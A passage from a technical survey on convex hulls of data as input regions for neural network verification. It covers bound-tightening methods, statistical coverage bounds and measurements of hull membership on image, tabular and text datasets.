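| nn4sys | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always produced the fewest subproblems, reducing their number by 96% on lsnc, but the extra work on each one could make it slower overall. On nn4sys, it took more than twice as long as relaxed clipping.

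Applying complete clipping only to selected neurons can be a good compromise between reducing the number of subproblems and saving time. On one CIFAR-10 network, clipping the 20 most promising neurons per layer cut the average number of subproblems from 6,109 to 4,462 and left the average time almost unchanged. Clipping all neurons cut the number to 1,882 but nearly doubled the time. On lsnc, clipping more neurons steadily reduced the time, from 13.4 seconds with none clipped to 7.7 with all.

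The specialised algorithm matters as much as the constraints. A round of clipping took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, while Gurobi took 2.5 seconds to solve the same linear programs fully. The average error in the bounds was 0.00085.

The verifier generated the constraints in these tests in two ways. First, it can discard the part of the box where the linear lower bound on the output already proves the property, and the remainder satisfies a linear inequality. Second, when it handles the case in which a ReLU is inactive, bound propagation turns that assumption into a linear inequality on the inputs.

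Zhou and colleagues say their method can also use constraints from other sources, but none of their experiments include linear input constraints supplied by a user. The nearest case is three control problems in which the region is the part of a large box where a trained function V lies between two values. V is nonlinear, so these regions are not polytopes. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN solved none of the problems within three days. On a model of a drone moving in two dimensions, relaxed clipping took 58 hours and complete clipping took 22. On a version with a larger region, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours.

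A hull with many facets could also exhaust GPU memory, because complete clipping needs memory proportional to the product of the number of subproblems, the width of the largest layer and the number of constraints.

### Exact and approximate bounds for constrained zonotopes

In *Out of the Shadows*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) measured a similar trade of precision for speed in the verifier CORA. As CORA shrinks the region that could still contain a counterexample, it adds constraints to a zonotope, usually a box. It then needs the smallest and largest values of the constrained zonotope in each dimension.

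Finding these values exactly takes two linear programs per dimension. The approximate method instead isolates one of the zonotope's coefficients in a constraint and sets the others to their most favourable values, as relaxed clipping does with inputs. It repeats this up to four times.

Koller and colleagues compared exact and approximate bounds on 45 ACAS Xu instances, with no time limit because the exact method could not finish any of them in the usual time. Both methods proved all 45. The exact method took 823.3 seconds on average and the approximate method 1.0 second, but the exact bounds barely reduced the average number of subproblems, from 277.6 to 277.0.

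This result may not carry over to a hull of records. Written as a constrained zonotope, such a hull has only one constraint, that the convex weights sum to one. When the approximate method isolates one weight and sets the others to zero, it gets an upper limit of 1, which the weight already had. The lower limit also stays at 0. The method therefore gives the same oversized region as dropping the constraint, even though the exact range of each input can be read directly from the records without a linear program.

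The difficulty returns when the verifier splits a set. CORA splits by adding constraints, then saves memory by storing only the bounds of each piece in its queue. This loses little information for the ACAS Xu boxes, but for a hull it would discard the relationships between inputs that made the hull useful.

### Splitting a hull

Li and colleagues describe two common rules for splitting a box in α,β-CROWN. One halves the longest edge, and the other halves the edge with the largest |aᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ), where uᵢ − lᵢ is the width of input i and aᵢ is its coefficient in the linear bound. The closed formula applies to each half, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

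A plane that cuts a hull creates a new corner wherever it crosses an edge. Cutting the sensor hull at x₁ = 5 adds only two corners, (5, 4) and (5, 6). But in four or more dimensions, every pair of records can form an edge. A plane with 50 records on each side can then create 2,500 new corners, and later cuts can add many more.

If the verifier stores the cut as a constraint instead, the extreme value may lie between records. The verifier can handle the constraint with a multiplier β, as in complete clipping. To bound x₁ + x₂ over the part of the sensor hull where x₁ ≤ 5, it adds β(5 − x₁) and takes the largest value among the records. With β = 2, the six values are 10, 9, 11, 11, 9 and 10, so the bound is 11, which is the exact maximum, reached at (5, 6). Trying each value of β takes one pass through the data. Each further cut adds a multiplier, so the search for good multipliers gets harder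 as the verifier cuts the hull into smaller pieces.

The verifier can also split the simplex of convex weights. It picks two records and computes their midpoint, then forms two sets of points by replacing one record or the other with the midpoint. The hulls of the two sets together cover the original hull, and neither set has more points than the original. But the two hulls overlap and may be barely smaller than the original. If the verifier splits the sensor hull between (0, 0) and (10, 10), each piece has an area of 18.5, compared with 19 for the whole.

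Splitting the surrounding box while keeping the hull's inequalities avoids both problems if the hull has few enough facets. Splitting on ReLU states leaves the records unchanged, but each case adds constraints on the inputs, and the last step again needs multipliers or a linear program.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments verifies the same network over both the box and the hull of the same records. Singh and colleagues compared relaxations over a single region, Zhou and colleagues added constraints that the verifier had derived, and Koller and colleagues compared two ways of bounding a set. Yarbrough and colleagues' docking example compares a box with a tighter region, but that region was not fitted to data.

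A direct comparison of the hull and the box would use the same network, properties, records and time limit for both, and count how many properties the verifier proves over each. It would need properties that are true over the hull but that the verifier cannot prove over the box, since a proof over the box already covers the hull. It should separate properties that are false over the box, where only a smaller region can help, from those that are true over the box, which a better relaxation or more time might prove.

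The comparison should also include a run that uses the hull only in the last step, and a run that uses the box with limits on the differences between pairs of inputs. The box with these limits did as well as the hull for the pump's warning signal.

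## Probability theory: how much unseen data a hull covers

A region's missed probability is the chance that a new input falls outside it, which equals one minus its coverage. For a box, this probability has an upper limit that depends only on the number of input variables and the number of records. For a hull, it depends on how many of the records are corners. Out of 10,000 records, a few dozen may be corners with two input variables, and nearly all may be corners with a hundred.

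### Efron's identity

Suppose an analyst takes the hull of n records and then receives one more, with all n + 1 drawn independently from the same probability distribution. The new record lies outside the hull of the others exactly when it is a corner of the hull of all n + 1. A record inside the old hull is a weighted average of the others, so it cannot be a corner, while a record outside is not such an average, so it must be one.

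Since all the records come from the same distribution, each of them is equally likely to be a corner. The probability for any one record is therefore the expected number of corners, E[V], divided by the number of records:

expected missed probability of a hull of n records = E[V_{n+1}]/(n + 1).

Bradley Efron published this identity in 1965. *Methods for Estimation of Convex Sets* (2017) notes that it holds for any distribution, provided a record counts as a corner only if it lies outside the hull of the other records. *Efron type identities for stopping sets and Poisson hulls* (2026) extends the identity to data sets whose size is random.

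If four points are chosen at random in a square, all four are corners of their convex hull with probability 25/36, by a formula of Valtr quoted in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021). Otherwise, three are corners and the fourth lies inside their triangle. The expected number of corners is therefore 133/36. Dividing by four gives the probability that a triangle with three random corners misses a fourth random point, which is 133/144, or about 92%.

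The same reasoning gives a rough estimate from a single data set. Four of the five pump records are corners of the hull. If the records were independent draws, this would suggest that a hull of four such records misses about 80% of new ones. The estimate for a box is 40%, because only (0, 0) and (4, 4) lie outside the box around the other four records.

### Bounds for boxes and template polytopes

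A new record falls outside the box only if it is higher or lower than all n earlier records in some input. At most one of the n + 1 records can be the sole highest in a given input, and each is equally likely to be, so the new record exceeds the upper limit for that input with probability at most 1/(n + 1). The same bound applies to falling below the lower limit. A box with d inputs has 2d limits, so the expected probability that a new record falls outside it is at most 2d/(n + 1).

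The argument works for any direction c, with the weighted sum c·x in place of a single input. If the analyst fixes m directions before seeing the data, a new record falls outside the template polytope with probability at most m/(n + 1).

With ten inputs and 10,000 records, the bound for the box is 20/10,001, or about 0.2%. Limiting the difference between every pair of inputs, in both orders, adds 90 directions and raises the bound to 110/10,001, or about 1.1%. Limiting only one difference adds two directions and lowers coverage by at most 0.02 percentage points.

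These bounds hold for every distribution, but no such bound exists for the hull. If the records lie on a circle, each one is a corner of the hull, and the hull contains no new record, even with only two inputs.

Over a long period of operation, new records will break some of the limits. *The Duality of the Volumes and the Numbers of Vertices* (2021) extends Efron's argument to several new points at once, and the same reasoning applies to a single limit. If no two records tie, the highest of n + k records is among the k new ones with probability k/(n + k). Each limit set by the first 10,000 records therefore has a 50% chance of being broken by the next 10,000.

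### Directions fitted to the same data

The bound m/(n + 1) fails if the analyst chooses the directions from the records that also set the limits. The proof treats the new record and the old ones alike, but only the old ones influenced the choice.

The hull is an example of how large the error can be, since it is a template polytope whose directions come from its own sides. For three random points in a square, m and n are both 3, and the formula would give a missed probability of at most 75%, whereas the true figure is 92%.

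Principal axes, the directions that the rotated box uses, have the same problem. Suppose 20 records have 50 inputs each. The records lie in a flat subspace of at most 19 dimensions, so they do not vary along some principal axes. With limits at both ends of one such axis, the formula gives a missed probability of at most 2/21, or 9.5%. But almost every new record falls outside those limits, for the same reason that Barbiero and colleagues give for hulls with more inputs than records. With many records and few inputs, the error is usually small, but the formula no longer guarantees this.

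The bound holds again if the analyst splits the data, computes the principal axes from one part, and measures how far the other part extends along them. With ten inputs and two halves of 5,000 records each, the resulting box misses on average at most 20/5,001 of unseen data, or about 0.4%. The analyst can then widen the box to include the first half as well, because enlarging a region never lowers its coverage.

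### Corners in low dimensions

In 1963, Rényi and Sulanke calculated the expected number of corners of the convex hull of random points in a polygon. For n points spread uniformly over a square, it is (8/3)·ln n plus a bounded term. *On the boundary structure of the convex hull of random points* (2021) recalls that each corner of the polygon contributes (2/3)·ln n to this number, almost all of it from hull edges that cut across an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of that corner.

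A hull of 10,000 such points has about 25 corners, and a hull of a million has about 37. By Efron's identity, about 0.25% of new points fall outside the hull of 10,000, which is about six times as many as fall outside the box (at most 0.04%).

A hull has more corners when its points are drawn from a rounder shape. *On the Expected Complexity of Random Convex Hulls* (2011) proves that the expected number of corners grows no faster than n^(1/3) for n points in a disc. At that rate, eight times as many records give twice as many corners and reduce the probability that a new record falls outside the hull to a quarter of its previous value.

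### Corners in high dimensions

A short argument attributed to Elekes limits how much of a ball the hull of points in it can cover. Suppose the ball has radius 1 and is centred at the origin. Any point x in the hull of the records x₁, …, x_n is a weighted average of them, so x·x is the same weighted average of the numbers x·xᵢ. At least one record therefore satisfies x·xᵢ ≥ x·x, so x lies in the smaller ball whose diameter runs from the origin to xᵢ.

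The hull thus lies inside the union of n balls of radius at most ½. Each has at most 1/2^d of the unit ball's volume, so the hull covers at most n/2^d of the unit ball. In 30 dimensions, the hull of a million records covers less than 0.1% of it.

*On the 1-convexity of random points in the d-dimensional spherical layer* (2018) gives a related condition for n records drawn independently and uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. All of them are corners with probability above 1 − α if n < √(α·2^d). In 50 dimensions, up to 3.3 million such records will all be corners with probability above 99%.

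Bárány and Füredi found the threshold in 1988, also for n independent, uniform points in a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that every point is a corner of the hull tends to one if n is smaller than 2^(d/2) by a factor of a suitable power of d, and to zero if n is larger by such a factor.

Balestriero and colleagues restate this as a threshold for covering a new point, which they say almost surely lies in the hull when n exceeds 2^(d/2)/d and almost surely lies outside it when n is below that number. Only the second claim is correct. In 20 dimensions their threshold is about 51 records, but even 10,000 records cover less than 1% of the ball. When some record first stops being a corner, a new point is still very unlikely to fall in the hull.

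Covering most of the volume takes far more data. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) collects the known results for uniformly distributed points. In a d-dimensional cube, the expected share of the volume inside the hull jumps from near zero to near one at about 2.14^d records. In a ball, the jump comes at about d^(d/2) records, which grows faster than any exponential. *Random volumes in d-dimensional polytopes* (2020) shows that exponentially many records suffice for a simplex, as they do for a cube.

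The table gives the orders of magnitude these formulas imply. The theorems hold in the limit, so the figures for ten inputs are only a guide.

| Inputs | Some record in a ball stops being a corner | Hull fills most of a cube | Hull fills most of a ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 4 million | 10¹³ |
| 50 | 3 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10⁴² |
| 100 | 10¹⁵ | 10³³ | 10¹⁰⁰ |

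The dimension that determines coverage can be smaller than the number of inputs. Balestriero and colleagues simulated normally distributed data confined to a flat four-dimensional subspace, and adding inputs without enlarging the subspace did not change coverage. When they sampled points from a single curve that bends through every dimension, the data needed to cover new points grew exponentially with the number of inputs, even though one number is enough to describe a position on the curve. Linear relations between inputs, such as two sensors that nearly agree, therefore help a hull cover new data, but curved relations do not. Real data are rarely uniform, so their coverage has to be measured.

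### Testing one region on held-out records

The results so far are averages over many possible data sets, but a system in operation uses a region fitted to one. The simplest guarantee for that region comes from checking it against M records that were not used to build it. If a new input falls outside the region with probability ε, all M records fall inside with probability (1 − ε)^M, which is about 5% when ε = 3/M. So if all M records do fall inside, we can be 95% confident that the region misses at most about 3/M of new inputs, or 0.3% when M is 1,000.

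Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, give the exact version for k misses. The bound is the largest ε that satisfies

Σ C(M, j)·ε^j·(1 − ε)^(M−j) ≥ β, summed over j from 0 to k,

where β is the accepted chance of being wrong. Five misses in 1,000 give a bound of 1.05% at 95% confidence. The formula works for any shape of region in any number of dimensions.

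The analyst can add the missed records to the hull afterwards, since this cannot reduce coverage, but must still count them as misses. For the same reason, a bound for the hull of 9,000 records also holds for the hull of all 10,000, including the 1,000 held-out records.

### The scenario approach

Holding records back to test the region leaves fewer for building it. The scenario approach, which Campi and Garatti developed with others, uses every record for both. It treats each record as a constraint on an optimisation problem, then assesses the solution by the number of records needed to reproduce it. In *Scen-Opt*, Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026) call this number the complexity.

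Campi and Garatti (2023), in *Compression, Generalization and Learning*, extend the idea to any rule that compresses a data set into a smaller one and gives the same result after any of the left-out records are deleted. Keeping only the corners of the hull is such a rule, because deleting the other records leaves the hull unchanged. A new record changes the set of corners exactly when it falls outside the hull, so their bound on the probability that the compressed set changes is also a bound on the missed probability.

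For n records and k corners, the bound ε is the solution of

(β/n)·Σ [C(j, k)/C(n, k)]·(1 − ε)^(−(n−j)) = 1, summed over j from k to n − 1.

With 10,000 records and 25 corners, this gives a missed probability of at most 0.42% at 95% confidence. Reducing the chance of error from 5% to one in a million raises the bound only to 0.64%. Campi and Garatti also give an explicit formula, but advise against using it for calculations. Here it would give 1.05%.

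If no single input value has positive probability, the theory also gives a lower bound on the share of new inputs that a hull misses. With 95% confidence, a hull with 9,000 corners among 10,000 records misses at least 70% of new inputs, even by the looser explicit formula. Counting corners can therefore show, before anyone runs a verifier, that a hull covers too little to be useful.

For large data sets, the bound approaches the share of corners, k/n. *A Theory of the Risk for Optimization with Relaxation* (2020) established such a limit for optimisation problems. Garatti and Campi (2026) prove in *Learning by Compression* that, at any fixed confidence, the margin needed above k/n shrinks as 1/√n, regardless of k. This is the same rate as for estimating the probability of an event chosen in advance, so fitting the region to the data does not slow convergence.

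Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*. They show that the mean squared difference between the share of records that are corners of the hull and the probability that the hull misses is at most (6d + 7)/n. Their proof uses the fact that any point in a hull is an average of at most d + 1 records, so deleting any other record leaves the point inside. In one of their examples, 100 random points in a rectangle gave 15 corners, and the hull missed 9.2% of the area. With ten inputs and 10,000 records, their bound allows a typical error of 8 percentage points, which is too large to certify a small missed probability.

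### Held-out records or corner counts

Dietrich and colleagues compared held-out testing with a scenario bound on 3,000 simulated states of two systems, accepting a one-in-a-billion chance of error. They used regions defined by sums of bell-shaped functions, not hulls. Holding out half the data for testing gave bounds of 1.8% for an oscillator and 2.6% for a quadrotor, while the scenario method gave 3.5% and 5.1%. Held-out testing took less than a minute. The scenario method took 22 minutes for the oscillator and 5.5 hours for the quadrotor because it refitted the region after removing each state.

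When a hull has few corners, the scenario bound can instead be tighter than the held-out bound. For 10,000 uniform points in a square, the scenario bound is 0.42%. If the analyst builds the hull from 5,000 of the points and tests it on the other 5,000, about 22 should fall outside, which gives a bound of 0.63%. Finding the corners requires only the linear programs described earlier, with no refitting. Held-out testing is better when new records are easy to get or the region is too complicated for the scenario theory.

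For a template polytope, the scenario approach gives a bound before the data arrive. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, state a version that also allows the analyst to discard r records. With m directions, the missed probability is at most ε, except with probability β, if

C(r + m − 1, r)·Σ C(n, i)·ε^i·(1 − ε)^(n−i) ≤ β, summed over i from 0 to r + m − 1.

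For ten inputs, 10,000 records and no discards, the bound at 95% confidence is 0.28% for the box and 1.3% for the box with pairwise differences, slightly above the averages of 0.2% and 1.1%. If the analyst discards ten outliers, each of which must set one of the box's limits when it is removed, the bound for the box rises to 0.74%.

Counting the supporting records after fitting may give a tighter bound. If the ten inputs rise and fall together, a few records can set all 20 limits of the box. With eight such records, the scenario bound falls from 0.28% to 0.19%. Software by Wooding and colleagues computes these bounds for linear programs, including those that fit a box or a template polytope.

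### Enlarging the hull by a margin

An analyst can raise coverage by extending the hull by a distance q in every input coordinate. The enlarged region is easy to use in bound propagation because the maximum of a linear function a·x over it equals the maximum over the records plus q·(|a₁| + … + |a_d|).

Split conformal prediction, which Dietrich and colleagues describe for fitted regions in general, can set the margin q from held-out records. The analyst chooses an acceptable missed probability α and finds, for each of K held-out records, the smallest margin that would include it. The margin q is the ⌈(K + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these, which is the 990th smallest when K = 999 and α = 1%. With these values, the enlarged region misses at most 1% of new inputs on average over repeated samples. For a single region, the missed probability is at most 1.6% with 95% confidence. The analyst has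 to choose α before looking at the results, and Dietrich and colleagues point out an earlier paper in which α was chosen afterwards.

Extending a hull by a small margin is sometimes enough to cover unseen data. The hull of 1,000 random points on a circle of radius 1 contains none of the new points drawn from that circle, but extending it outward by 0.001 covers the entire circle in more than 99.9% of such data sets.

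In high dimensions, the required margin can be very large. Suppose 10,000 records have 100 independent inputs, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A new record typically lies about 10 from the centre, but the old records extend only about 3.9 in that direction. To include the new record, the analyst would have to scale the hull about its centre by a factor of at least 2.6, which multiplies its volume by more than 10⁴⁰.

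Even a moderate margin around the hull can make a proof impossible. In the two-sensor example, the property requires the readings to differ by at most 2, and over the hull they differ by at most 1. A margin of q in each input raises that maximum to 1 + 2q, so the property becomes false once q exceeds 0.5, or 5% of each sensor's range. Scaling the hull about its centre by a factor of up to 2 would preserve the property, but at a factor of 2 the region would include readings from −5 to 15.

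No margin turns a statistical guarantee into certainty without further assumptions. Dietrich and colleagues argue that certainty requires knowledge of how the system behaves between samples, such as a limit on how fast its outputs change. It also requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### When future inputs differ from the records

All these guarantees assume that the records are independent and that future inputs come from the same distribution. They hold whatever that distribution is, but if either assumption fails, the percentages can be badly wrong.

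Suppose 10,000 readings of one sensor follow a normal distribution. On average, 0.02% of new readings fall outside the interval between the lowest and highest of these. If wear later doubles the standard deviation, almost 6% do, nearly 300 times as many. A limit on how much the distribution changes would limit this increase. For example, if no set of inputs becomes more than twice as likely as before, the probability of falling outside the interval at most doubles. But the old readings cannot establish that such a limit holds.

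Dependence between records causes a less visible error. Suppose a slow machine produces 100 independent states, and a logger stores each one 100 times, giving 10,000 records. For ten inputs, the formula then gives a missed probability of at most 0.2% for the box, but with only 100 independent records the correct bound is about 20%. Held-out testing does not reveal the error if the analyst splits the records at random, because almost every held-out record has a copy in the other part. The analyst should instead hold back whole days or whole runs of the machine.

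The network can also change the distribution. If it replaces a human operator, its decisions will lead the machine into states that the operator avoided, and data recorded under the operator do not represent those states.

Even when the assumption holds, a small percentage can amount to many inputs. If a controller takes one reading per second and the missed probability is 0.3%, about 260 readings a day will fall outside its region on average.

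Coverage also bounds the probability of a violation. Once a verifier has proved a property over the region, only an input outside it can violate the property, so a violation is at most as probable as an input falling outside. Running the network on the held-out inputs gives the same kind of bound without a verifier. If none of 1,000 held-out inputs produces a violation, the probability of a violation is at most about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. That bound no longer holds when the distribution changes, but the proof still holds for every input inside the region, and a run-time check can identify the inputs that fall outside.

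## Measurements on image, tabular and text data

In the standard image datasets, practically no new image falls inside the convex hull of the training images. In tabular datasets, which usually have fewer inputs, a sizeable share of new records falls inside the hull. For text, researchers have measured only simpler regions used in place of the hull.

### Images

Balestriero and colleagues measured hull membership on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). For MNIST and CIFAR, they tested 10,000 images against the hull of 50,000 others. For ImageNet, they tested 100,000 images against the hull of a million others. An MNIST image consists of 784 numbers, a CIFAR image of 3,072 and an ImageNet image of 150,528.

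They reduced the images either by keeping only a central patch or by smoothing the whole image and keeping fewer pixels. The share of test images inside the hull fell roughly exponentially as they kept more pixel values. It was negligible well before they reached their maximum of 147 values, which is 19% of an MNIST image and about 0.1% of an ImageNet image.

The result for patches also applies to whole images. If an image is a weighted average of training images, its central patch is the same weighted average of their central patches. The share of whole images inside the hull of the training images therefore cannot exceed the share of central patches inside the hull of the training patches.

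### Learned features

The layers of a trained network turn an image into a list of features. If the features of new images fell inside the hull of the training features, an analyst could treat the features as the input and verify only the layers that follow. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with the 512 features of ResNet18, a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet. They picked 10, 20 or 30 features at random and compared them with random weighted sums of the pixels. The table gives the percentage of test images inside the hull.

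| Collection | 10 random sums | 20 random sums | 30 random sums | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83 | 12 | 0 | 95 | 52 | 14 |
| CIFAR | 89 | 41 | 15 | 92 | 21 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 81 | 48 | 22 | 90 | 26 | 1 |

For photographs, 20 or 30 learned features gave lower coverage than the same number of random sums. Picking 30 of the 512 features discards dimensions, as cropping an image does, so coverage with all 512 cannot be higher than with 30.

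In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) obtained the same result with a network trained on CIFAR-10 itself. Every test image lay outside the convex hull of the training set, both in the pixels and in the 64 features that the network computes just before its final classification.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that the number of features overstates how many dimensions the data have. He illustrates this with two neurons that respond to a single quantity, each most strongly at a different value. As the quantity changes, the pair of responses traces a curve. A new value between two training values lies inside their hull on the original scale, but its pair of responses lies off the straight line between the two training pairs.

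To find such hidden scales, he trained autoencoders, networks that compress a list of numbers into a shorter one and then reconstruct the original. He applied them to the last 128 features of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers and passed the reconstructed features to each classifier's final layer. Eight compressed numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy. In this compressed space, the vast majority of test images lay inside the training hull.

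Tens of thousands of points in four dimensions should give high coverage, whatever the data represent. Compression can also move points from outside a hull to inside it. Balestriero and colleagues demonstrated this with the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others. When they used eight common methods to draw the corners in two dimensions, many corners falsely appeared to lie among the rest.

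The two findings are compatible because the compression is not linear. A hull in the compressed space corresponds to a curved region in the feature space, which a verifier cannot take as a polytope. An analyst could instead place the autoencoder's decoder before the final layer and verify the two together, much as the cGAN benchmark does with its image generator. The proof would then apply to reconstructed features, which differ slightly from the real ones.

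### Distance from the hull

Yousefzadeh also measured how far outside the hull the test images lie. For each one, he computed the closest point of the hull by finding the convex weights that minimise the distance. In CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the furthest test image was about 3,500 from the hull. Pairs of training images were 4,838 apart on average and 13,621 at most.

He describes classifying the test images as a moderate degree of extrapolation, but the distance is large for a verifier. To include the furthest test image, an analyst would have to extend the hull by at least 3,500/√3,072 ≈ 63 in every pixel value, a quarter of the full range. Casadio and colleagues mention that a verifier could handle a neighbourhood of a tenth of the range on a collection of clothing images, and such a neighbourhood surrounds a single image rather than a whole hull.

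The point of the hull closest to a test image is usually an average of a small number of training images, 26 in one example. This point is considerably closer to the test image than any single training image is, but moving the test image there visibly changes the object it shows.

Real images lie nearer to their hull than random data do. When Yousefzadeh shuffled the pixels within the images, the test images stayed outside the hull and their distances from it grew. Points with random pixel values were even further away. He reports that shuffling increased the distances by orders of magnitude, which is hard to reconcile with his other figures. A point with random pixel values lies about 4,100 from the average of the training points, which is in the hull. So even the random points, his most distant case, are typically no more than 4,100 from the hull, only 1.2 times as far as the furthest real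 image. A hundredfold increase would require real images to lie within about 40 of the hull, yet the two most similar training images are 701 apart.

### Tables of measurements

Barbiero and colleagues tested hull membership on 109 public data sets, with 47 to 44,819 records and 2 to 3,758 inputs each. They divided each data set into ten parts and tested each part against the hull of the other nine. The linear program printed in their paper omits the condition that the weights be non-negative, but their published code calls a solver that imposes it by default, so the measurements should be sound.

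A formula fitted to the share of test records inside the hull explains 88% of the variation in that share between data sets. In the formula, the share rises with the correlation between inputs within each class and falls with the proportion of redundant inputs. For a data set with average values of both, it gives a share of about 27%. Data sets with strongly correlated inputs also tended to have fewer inputs, so the formula may partly reflect the number of inputs.

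The study also compared how well three kinds of classifier performed inside and outside the hull. The table gives their average F1 scores, which measure accuracy from 0 to 1 and account for both false alarms and missed cases.

| Classifier | Training records | Test records inside the hull | Test records outside the hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Support vector machine | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
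| Random forest | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

All three classifiers did worse on test records outside the hull, by 0.04 to 0.09. The difference may not come entirely from the hull, because a data set whose test records all fall outside contributes only to the outside scores in the last column. None of the classifiers was a neural network. Barbiero and colleagues also caution that people tend to publish data sets on which machine learning already works well.

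### Whether falling outside predicts errors

In tabular data, points outside the hull have a moderately higher error rate. In image data, hull membership predicts almost nothing about errors, because nearly every test image is outside the hull and good networks still classify most of them correctly. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that hull membership is a poor indicator of how well a network handles new data.

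Bonnasse-Gahot's later experiments support this even where the hull covers most test images. Among classifiers compressed to the same number of dimensions, he saw no obvious relation between accuracy and the share of test images in the hull. Closeness to the training images was a better guide to accuracy, and the effect was stronger in the more accurate networks. Barbiero and colleagues had anticipated the reason, which is that a point just outside the hull can have many more training records nearby than a point inside it that lies in a large gap.

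Hull membership therefore shows only whether a proof over the hull applies to the input, not how reliable the prediction is.

### One region for 1,904 sentences

The most direct attempt to use a hull of data for verification was on text. In 2022, Casadio and colleagues wanted to prove that a classifier always recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Some laws require a chatbot to disclose this. The data set contains positive sentences such as "are you a chatbot", ambiguous ones such as "are you a man or a woman?", and negative ones. The language model Sentence-BERT encoded each sentence as 384 numbers.

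The original plan was to enclose the 1,904 positive training sentences in a convex hull and prove that the classifier labels every point inside it as positive. Boxes were used instead, because the exact hull was considered too slow to compute and an approximate hull with fewer corners contained too few sentences. The table gives the percentage of sentences inside each replacement for the exact hull.

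| Region | Training positive | New positive | New negative | New ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 100.00 | 74.26 | 7.25 | 28.43 |
| Rotated box | 100.00 | 54.90 | 0.78 | 1.96 |
| Shrunken box | 8.19 | 5.15 | 0.00 | 1.96 |
| Shrunken rotated box | 79.69 | 39.46 | 0.00 | 1.96 |
| 29 boxes, one per cluster | 100.00 | 15.20 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| 4 rotated boxes, one per cluster | 100.00 | 36.52 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

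The percentages are consistent with a test set of 408 positive, 510 negative and 102 ambiguous sentences, so 0.98% and 1.96% correspond to one and two ambiguous sentences.

Rotating the box excluded nearly all the negative and ambiguous sentences, but also about a quarter of the new positive sentences that the unrotated box had contained. Casadio and colleagues shrank the boxes or divided the data into clusters to exclude negative training sentences. Shrinking the unrotated box discarded almost all the training sentences, while shrinking the rotated one kept 80% of them. Rotation also reduced the number of clusters needed from 29 to four.

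These figures agree with the coverage bounds from the previous section. For 384 inputs and 1,904 records, a box should miss at most 768/1,905, or 40.3%, of new positive sentences on average, and this one missed 25.7%. The rotated box missed 45.1%, but the bound does not apply to it because its directions came from the same sentences that set its limits.

The exact hull lies inside the rotated box, so it can contain at most 54.90% of the new positive sentences, the box's figure in the table. With so many dimensions, it probably contains far fewer. Measuring the true figure would have taken only 408 membership tests.

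### The failed proofs

For verification, Casadio and colleagues merged the positive and ambiguous sentences into one class and trained small three-layer networks that classified 95% to 96% of test sentences correctly. They tried 35 combinations of region, encoding and training method. They trained some networks on up to 100,000 extra points per class, and others on the points inside a box where the network performed worst. The verifier was ERAN, a program from ETH Zurich that relies mainly on bound propagation, and it verified none of the boxes in 384 dimensions.

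The researchers attribute this partly to volume. The largest cubes that ERAN could verify around single sentences had ε = 0.001, or edges of 0.002, and the fitted boxes were larger in volume by hundreds of orders of magnitude. In 384 dimensions, that ratio corresponds to edges only some 70 times longer, since a cube with the volume they report for the fitted boxes has edges of about 0.15. But the verified cubes had no practical use. Their corners are only 0.02 from the centre, while the closest sentences in the data are about 0.05 apart, so none of the cubes contained a second known sentence.

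They then reduced the encodings from 384 numbers to 30 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. ERAN now verified two small boxes, containing six and three sentences. The sentences in each box were essentially variants of one sentence with typing errors, such as "who am i chatting iwth?". The proofs succeeded only for networks trained to resist worst-case inputs.

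ERAN can fail to prove a property that holds, and Casadio and colleagues report no counterexamples. The experiment therefore does not show whether proofs failed on the larger boxes because the boxes contained misclassified points, which a tighter region might exclude, or because ERAN's bounds were too loose.

### A separate region for each sentence

Casadio and colleagues returned to the problem in 2024, using many small regions instead of one large one. For each positive sentence, they generated variants, encoded the sentence and each variant as 30 numbers, and drew a rotated box around them. They made the variants by adding typing errors, by changing words, such as their tense or order, and by using Polyjuice, a language model that rewrites sentences. Besides the questions about robots, they used 2,917 medical and non-medical queries for a chatbot that should recognise when someone is asking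 for medical advice.

Each set of regions has two scores. Verifiability is the percentage of regions for which the verifier proves that the network gives every point the right label. Generalisability is the percentage of newly generated variants that fall inside at least one region. The table shows both scores for an ordinarily trained network with 128 hidden neurons. The boxes around variants are built from robot questions with changed words and from Polyjuice's versions of the medical queries.

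| Data and regions | Generalisability | Verifiability, ERAN | Verifiability, Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot: cubes, ε = 0.005 | 1.95 | 88.67 | – |
| Robot: cubes, ε = 0.05 | 38.47 | 0.00 | 1.79 |
| Robot: one shrunken box | 50.91 | 0.00 | – |
| Robot: boxes around variants | 47.67 | 1.80 | 11.69 |
| Medical: cubes, ε = 0.005 | 0.09 | 97.86 | – |
| Medical: cubes, ε = 0.05 | 28.49 | 5.00 | 37.96 |
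| Medical: one shrunken box | 37.13 | 0.00 | – |
| Medical: boxes around variants | 28.74 | 50.09 | 61.57 |

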